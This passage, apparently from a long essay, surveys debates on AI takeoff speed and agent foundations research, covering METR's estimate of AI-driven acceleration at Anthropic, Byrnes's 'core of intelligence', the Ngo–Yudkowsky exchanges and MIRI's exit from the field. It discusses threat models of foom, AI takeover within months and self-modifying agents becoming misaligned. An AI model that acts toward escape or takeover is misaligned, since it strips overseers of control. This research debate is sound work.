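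By 2026 it was hard to maintain that general methods work only in narrow domains, since laboratories were training the same models to browse the web and to build financial models in Excel. But the way they train these models is evidence for Hanson. The blogger invertedpassion (2026) describes in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* how laboratories buy practice environments by the thousand. To teach a model to handle a cross-border company buyout, for example, a supplier hires a professional in the field to set up a simulated office with documents and spreadsheets and write the criteria for success. The model then practises there. Supplying such data has become a business of about $10 billion. A mind with a single general method for acquiring content should not need people to prepare separate training for each small sector of the economy. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar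 point in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), arguing that if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, it is pointless to train them in one skill after another beforehand.

The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of the companies that make them, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. invertedpassion adds that Anthropic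 was about to sell shares to the public and had an interest in appearing to accelerate.

AI now helps to improve AI by a measurable amount. This is more than Hanson's examples from the history of tools would suggest, but it is still far from a foom. One doubling of research speed cannot show whether the faster research will produce models that double the speed again, as an explosion would require.

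Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that self-improvement would either stall or explode, and was unlikely to proceed at a pace people could follow. So far, people have been able to follow it. He could reply that today's models do not yet improve themselves in the way he meant, because they do not rewrite the algorithms they think with. They help people train a successor, which takes time and many chips. This delay slows the process, much as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor.

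Some people expect the slow phase to end soon. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AIs might take over within six to twelve months. His forecast is weaker evidence than the measurements, but it is notable because he had long defended a gradual takeoff.

The evidence on locality is mixed. Lambert (2026) observes in *Where I stand on RSI* that only a few organisations, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, run thousands of AI agents at once to improve their own work. That is much more concentrated than the broad economy of AIs Hanson described. But at least two large companies are doing this in public view, whereas Yudkowsky had in mind an AI in a box in a basement.

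METR's figures do not show Anthropic leaving other developers behind either. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up on its index of abilities fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This supports Hanson's claim that improvements transfer easily from one team to another, since Anthropic would otherwise have little reason to hide them. But a company that keeps its methods secret can keep a lead for a while, as the em project in Shulman's guest posts did. How local the takeoff becomes may depend less on whether AIs think in different languages than on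 how long companies can keep secrets and how much a few months' lead is worth when progress is speeding up.

### The core as something still undiscovered

Another possibility is that language models provide little evidence about a compact core because they don't have one, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2025. He believes in a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet, and he sees language models as a way to work around its absence with huge amounts of computing and engineering.

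His evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks it is more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns language, movement and science. The genome that specifies it is fairly small. People can learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot in a few hours, without anyone building a practice environment for them first. On this view, the market in practice environments is a sign of what language models lack, whereas Hanson would say it shows what any mind needs. Both men can explain today's training methods, so the methods alone aren't enough to show which of them is right.

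Byrnes's predictions are more extreme than most of what Yudkowsky said in 2008. He guesses that a single consumer graphics card could both train and run an AI at human level and speed. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to follow within two years, after at most about thirty person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, puts the same step at millions of person-years.

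Language models get near human level quickly by imitating human text, but have more trouble going beyond what people already know. An AI that learns from scratch has to reach human level by itself, and Byrnes thinks that it could then keep improving the same way, as DeepMind's game-playing programs did. He therefore expects a sudden jump, or foom, even without recursive self-improvement. In his view, an AI that can do excellent AI research would already have made most of that jump.

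One commenter objected that brains are messier than language models, which makes them strange evidence for something simpler. The genome is small next to a trained model but far larger than the code that trains one, which leaves room for many special tricks, so its size doesn't settle this. Another commenter calculated that a brain-sized network would need 100 terabytes of memory, thousands of times what a gaming card holds, if each of the brain's 100 trillion connections takes one byte. Treating a connection as one number is crude, but for a gaming card to be enough, Byrnes would have to be right that the brain wastes nearly all of its connections.

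Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, is willing to suppose that human-level AI needs a new approach, but he doesn't expect a sudden jump. He estimates when the approach might arrive using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *T* years has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting another *t*. The transformer is nine years old, so it has a 9/12 chance of lasting three more years, and there is a 25% chance that something equally important appears before then. He thinks laboratories would turn to the new approach only when language models stopped improving, and that progress would then continue at about the old rate. But if the new approach needed a thousandth of the computing power, as Byrnes expects, a laboratory with today's data centres would almost certainly progress faster.

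Byrnes has at least made testable predictions. He predicted that language models would never found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help, whatever anyone added to them. He also expected them to remain "a mundane productivity enhancer" for researchers, like a search engine or a code editor. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic already counts against the second prediction.

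Byrnes's later post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* proposes a cleaner test, a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on data that contains no linear algebra and nothing that depends on it. Byrnes holds that language models cannot develop useful new concepts and work them into their own weights without outside help. If the model invented linear algebra and built on it, he would be wrong about what language models lack. The idea of an undiscovered core would also look doubtful if neuroscientists worked out how the cortex learns and the resulting program did no better than a transformer.

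## The dispute over agent foundations research, 2010–2026

If intelligence has a compact core, researchers might work out how a safe AI should think before anybody builds a dangerous one. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, set out how much depends on this. They asked how "intelligible" intelligence is, meaning how far efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from a few simple principles, as in physics, rather than being a collection of special cases. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had said that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the Manhattan Project coming last. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby took the opposite view and compared the mind to a Swiss army knife.

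Salamon and her co-authors expected that if intelligence is intelligible, human-level AI would come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning. Neuroscientists would understand why the brain works before they could copy one, so brain-inspired AI would arrive before ems. AIs smarter than people would be much better at designing AI, and their abilities might grow suddenly. But people might also understand intelligence well enough to design powerful AIs that are transparent enough to be shown safe. If intelligence is not intelligible, progress should be gradual, and the systems would be too complicated to prove safe. Intelligibility would therefore make a foom more likely and a theory of safe AI possible, which helps explain why MIRI was so worried about a foom and so interested in such a theory.

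Some of their theoretical evidence came from ideal learning algorithms. In Solomonoff induction, a learner considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives a program of *n* bits the weight 2^−n, and predicts by weighted vote. With unlimited computing power and enough data, it predicts any computable source at least as well as any computable method. Such an algorithm fits in 100 lines of Python, but no real computer can run it. It leaves open whether an efficient general learner exists and, if so, whether it would be simple.

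The No Free Lunch theorems count somewhat against a compact core. Roughly, no learning algorithm beats another across all possible worlds, so a learner does well only if its assumptions suit its surroundings. A general intelligence needs a world where some regularities hold nearly everywhere. People may also owe much of their success to inherited assumptions, as Hanson had argued about babies.

Salamon and colleagues compared a brain made of special tricks to the Manhattan phone book. No simple edit to the first half would produce the numbers in the second half, and no simple mutation should make such a brain much smarter. Yet brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates. However, people see and navigate very well but struggle with long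 mental arithmetic, which suggests that specific abilities evolve more easily than general ones. Human culture has advanced through both general inventions like the scientific method and specific ones like potato farming.

"How Intelligible Is Intelligence?" concluded, fairly, that the evidence "weakly" favoured intelligibility and was extremely preliminary. The argument from brain size looks better now that larger neural networks have proved more capable. But it shows only that adding more of the same structure can help, and people may still have no idea what the larger structure is doing.

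### What the research tries to do

Agent foundations research addresses two unrealistic assumptions in the usual theory of rational choice. The first is that an agent is separate from the world, like someone playing a video game who affects the game only through the controls. The second is that the agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. A real AI is part of the world it reasons about, and it has limited time to think. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes the aim as extending formal models to an agent that must reason about itself as it would about any other physical system.

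A small example shows why this is hard. A robot that can read its own program can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. To compare the options, it must work out what would happen if it took the $5. But suppose it can prove from its program that it will take the $10. Then "I take the $5" is false, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a false assumption, including that taking the $5 would make the robot a millionaire. A person would just imagine taking the other note, but nobody has a fully satisfactory account of how a machine that can read its own program should do the equivalent. An AI that rewrites itself would constantly face questions like this.

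MIRI made this sort of work its main focus in 2013, after several years spent mostly building communities concerned with catastrophic risks and better reasoning. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, explained the change in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't dealing with the problem and he didn't expect it to start. He had little hope that giving a careless project some useful results at the last minute would stop it from destroying the world, because its builders would have needed to design for safety from the beginning.

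Muehlhauser's reasons were more mixed. He thought technical problems attracted very able people and appealed to academics, and that some strategic questions could be answered only by trying to design a safe system. But he also thought the quickest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". That is awkward for the plan, because if the kluge comes first, a theory of clean design helps only if somebody has finished it by then or can persuade the builders to wait.

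Two machine learning researchers objected. Jacob Steinhardt doubted that safety had to be built in from the ground up, and thought more technical work would let people add it later. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, asked whether a vision system would make an AI dangerous merely because nobody could understand how it worked inside. Yudkowsky said he was "basically happy" to use such a system if its learning algorithm was well understood, its learned parameters were kept separate, and it made no decisions. He wouldn't accept the same opacity in the part of an AI that changes its own code. He also didn't trust statistical testing to settle the matter, since an AI that becomes superintelligent will be in conditions that no earlier test covered.

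### Momentum or fitness

In 2018 Richard Ngo traced his doubts about agent foundations to his disagreement with a mindset he called realism about rationality. Realists about rationality think intelligence is like momentum, which physicists can define with an exact equation and prove things about. Ngo thought it was more like evolutionary fitness. Biologists can't do without that idea, but they can't write down a simple formula for an animal's fitness, because it depends on the animal's whole body, its genes and its environment.

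He was mainly describing his position, and he argued for it only briefly, on the grounds that human and animal minds are messy, as are neural networks. He acknowledged that people cope well with tasks they never evolved to do, which supports the realists. But he replied that an animal can also thrive in a new habitat, and this doesn't make fitness any easier to put into an equation.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI, replied that messy examples don't rule out a simple theory. A fairly simple theory of planets can tell us which coastlines are possible, even though nobody expects a short formula for the coastline of Africa. She thought intelligence should have a simple theory because it is even more fundamental than physics, as we need intelligence to find the correct physics.

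Ngo answered that this doesn't make it simple, since we use mathematics to analyse noughts and crosses, and mathematics is far more complicated. Another participant pointed to the multiplication of matrices, or grids of numbers. The obvious method takes about n^3 steps for an *n* by *n* grid. Faster methods take about n^2.8 or n^2.4 steps, but they are progressively more complicated. The participant suggested that algorithms for intelligence might also get more complicated as they get better. Kosoy replied that there should then be a theory that predicts how intelligence depends on the length of a program and the computing power it uses.

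Such a theory may well exist, but it would be a theory of all possible minds. It would leave out the details of any particular AI, just as a theory of planets leaves out the geography of Africa, and somebody deciding whether to switch on that AI needs those details.

Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, later denied in a review that realism was the real disagreement. He considered his own view closer to the fitness side. He argued that even if fitness is a messy concept, biologists were much better off with a theory of evolution, and he wanted the equivalent for agents. A critic replied that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should study animals that take them, even if what makes animals fit is an interesting question. The critic also thought that people can build long chains of reasoning on exact concepts like those of physics, but that errors pile up quickly when the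 concepts are loose.

Demski's review led Ngo to restate his objection in 2020. He now accepted that a theory of the nature of intelligence could be useful, but he doubted that studying the limit of ever-higher intelligence was the way to find one. Einstein learned a lot by imagining motion at the speed of light, but Ngo thought it much less clear that anybody would have discovered evolution by imagining animals that live forever or have infinitely many children. "Perfect fitness" may not mean anything even though fitness does, and Ngo suspected the same of perfect rationality.

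This objection is better than the original because it concerns a method and not just a label. Demski partly agreed. He said that agent foundations researchers had inherited perfect rationality from decision theory and were trying to make it more realistic. His example was logical induction, a MIRI method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, although it still needs a huge amount of computing power. Ngo replied that this approach won't get far if its starting point is incoherent. Physicists can assume frictionless surfaces because they can measure how far a real surface departs from that ideal, but there is no accepted way to measure how far a trained network falls short of an ideal agent.

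### What the theory has predicted

Ngo pressed the point in 2021, when he and Yudkowsky debated over several sessions in a chat channel that MIRI had set up. They argued about expected utility theory, in which an agent scores each possible outcome *o* by a utility U(o) and picks the action *a* with the highest

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

where P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given the action. Its defenders point out that an agent whose choices don't fit any such formula can often be exploited. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where they started.

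In Ngo and Yudkowsky's second conversation, Yudkowsky said, "The human brain is large but the coherence in it is simple." He now thought the simplicity lay mainly in what all successful planning has in common, rather than in the brain's machinery. He thought this explained why brains that evolved on the savanna could also get people to the moon. In an earlier conversation, he had compared this to driving, saying that nobody can train a system to drive red cars well and find that it can't drive blue ones at all.

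Ngo asked which successful predictions the theory had made. Yudkowsky said its predictions mostly sounded like common sense, for example that when a regulation stops people from making money in one way, they look for another. He added that evolution and humans were the only two examples of general optimisers, so one had to reason from facts already known. Ngo replied that deep theories usually turn out to explain things nobody had thought of, and that people are very prone to overrate an elegant theory that fits old data.

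Ngo was right to worry about this. A theory can be true of people and still be of little use for understanding a mind built in a completely different way, which is the case that matters for safety. Yudkowsky did offer one prediction that researchers could try to check. He expected a large network that had learned to solve many novel problems to give weights to outcomes and to possible futures, and to divide its resources between competing plans roughly according to the product of the two weights.

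### A simple learner and a readable mind

The existence of a compact core would not be enough to show that agent foundations research is worth doing, because the core might be a learning algorithm. People could understand such an algorithm completely and still be unable to read what it had learned, as is already the case with language models, whose training procedure is short. Knowing the design doesn't even settle what kind of result to expect. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that training runs with identical architectures can produce very different models, some of which memorise their data while others find general rules.

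Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares accept much of this in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that intelligence can be understood in principle, and say scientists were wrong when they claimed nobody would ever explain life in terms of chemistry. The same human brain can chip a hand axe and design a nuclear reactor, so they think it must be using some general pattern. They add that researchers have already solved problems that once looked hopelessly philosophical, such as what it means for one hypothesis to be simpler than another. But they think there may be no short, complete description of how ChatGPT works, since the same behaviour could come from machinery in a thousand different places in the network. Deep Blue's programmers, by contrast, could explain every part of it.

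A shorter supplement, *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, answers "Probably" and mentions that people have worked out how one small neural network does addition. So there are at least four possibilities. In the table, a "learner" is whatever process produces the mind, such as a training algorithm or a team of programmers.

| Learner | Resulting mind | Example | What it implies for research |
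|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Readable | A small network that does addition | Theory can guide the design, and people can check the finished mind against it |
| Simple | Unreadable | A large language model | Understanding the learner is not enough; people also need ways to read trained networks or predict what training will produce |
| Complex | Readable | Deep Blue | Engineers can check the parts one by one and need theory mainly for how the parts interact |
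| Complex | Unreadable | Muehlhauser's "massive kluge" | People have to rely on testing and on limiting what the AI can do; theory can at best make the problem clearer |

Salamon and her co-authors hoped for a simple learner with a readable result, and treated simplicity and readability as one property. Such a discovery would also be dangerous, because anyone could use it to build a more powerful AI. Wei Dai, who worked on decision theory, gave this danger as a reason for stopping that work.

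Agent foundations research is harder to justify if the learner is simple and the result unreadable, but there is still a case for it. Rice and Manheim distinguish between an exact theory that would let people build at least one AI whose behaviour they can understand and predict, and one that would let them understand and predict the behaviour of every AI. The first is easier to achieve, but it helps only if developers are willing to build that particular AI. The second would apply to language models too. The researcher John Wentworth is aiming for something like the second, and compares it to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict how a gas will behave without following every molecule.

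The research could be useful even if intelligence has no simple core. Demski wrote in 2018 that "I don't think there's a true rationality out there in the world", and that he worked on agent foundations because he was still confused. He thought AI safety looked fairly hopeless while people were so unclear about what agency even is. A clearer idea of what a goal is, for example, might help someone look for goals inside a trained network. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that an imprecise theory won't stay reliable over the many steps from an idea about rationality to a working AI. His objection would be weaker if people only used the theory to decide what to look for, since they could then check for it directly.

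### MIRI leaves the field

MIRI has changed its strategy often. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed that a smarter mind would also be more moral. He gave up that assumption, and by about 2003 MIRI had turned to making AI safe. From 2017 it put most of its effort into a new, more engineering-heavy line of research. Soares wrote in 2020 that that research had "largely failed". His comment did not cover agent foundations, which continued on a smaller scale. In 2023 MIRI prioritized policy and communications and began to work for an international halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

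In June 2024 MIRI announced that it was parting ways with its agent foundations team (MIRI 2024). Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that such work would produce significant results in time, but they had not decided that intelligence lacks a compact theory. They also thought that people at their present level of ability shouldn't try to align superintelligence at all. They preferred to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by uploading minds, and leave the problem to the smarter people who resulted. Yudkowsky's plan thus came to include uploads, the "ems" of the 2008 debate.

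Some readers found the decision strange, and one asked why MIRI would stop supporting research that could use the time it was trying to buy. Another had drafted an open letter against the move but changed his mind after talking to the team, because he thought its members would do better in an organisation that believed in their work. In August, Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not found funding, but was returning to his research anyway. MIRI (2025) described its main work as raising the alarm about the race to superintelligence, and its updates in autumn 2026 were about its book, a news channel and Chinese policy.

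### Who still does it

The field is now small and scattered. Shallow Review's *Theory*, part of a survey of AI safety research in 2025, lists ten papers under agent foundations and four under "tiling agents", the problem of how an AI could modify itself without becoming misaligned. About 35 people were expected at an agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, according to Iliad's *Announcing*. Iliad, which supports applied mathematics for AI alignment, planned a broader meeting for 150 to 200 people in Berkeley that August.

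Alex Altair, one of the remaining researchers, explained in *Agent foundations* (2025) why he does no experiments. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and he thinks it would be too dangerous to build one just to study it. He doesn't believe today's models show the phenomenon he is interested in. He compares his work to Alan Turing's, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936 using mathematics rather than experiments on computers. Altair thinks researchers already have enough information about agents and need to understand it better.

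In a long critical comment on his essay, one reader challenged the comparison, arguing that people remember the few elegant theories that turned out to describe the world and forget the many that didn't, and that computation may be an unusually easy idea to make exact. The commenter also saw little reason to trust what a theory implies about the first dangerous AI if it explained nothing about humans or current AI models, which are both at least partly agents and available to study. Another reader replied that a few successes of pure thought, such as Einstein's, have been valuable enough to make up for many failures.

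The commenter is right about testing. Altair can reasonably say an experiment wouldn't help him prove a theorem, but he also needs to know whether the theorem describes anything real. People could start by checking where the behavior of current AI agents matches the theory and where it doesn't.

Some of the newer groups are closer to machine learning. Dellago describes plans for AIXI Labs, named after an ideal agent that combines Solomonoff induction with planning. Its founders want to strengthen the technical argument that superintelligence is dangerous and to build prototypes of safeguards based on theory. Iliad's programmes also cover singular learning theory, which studies how the structure of a model affects what it learns. Gietelink Oldenziel has announced three more groups of Iliad fellows before the end of 2026, arguing that new people should start as soon as possible because there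 is little time left, which is much the same reason MIRI gave for stopping.
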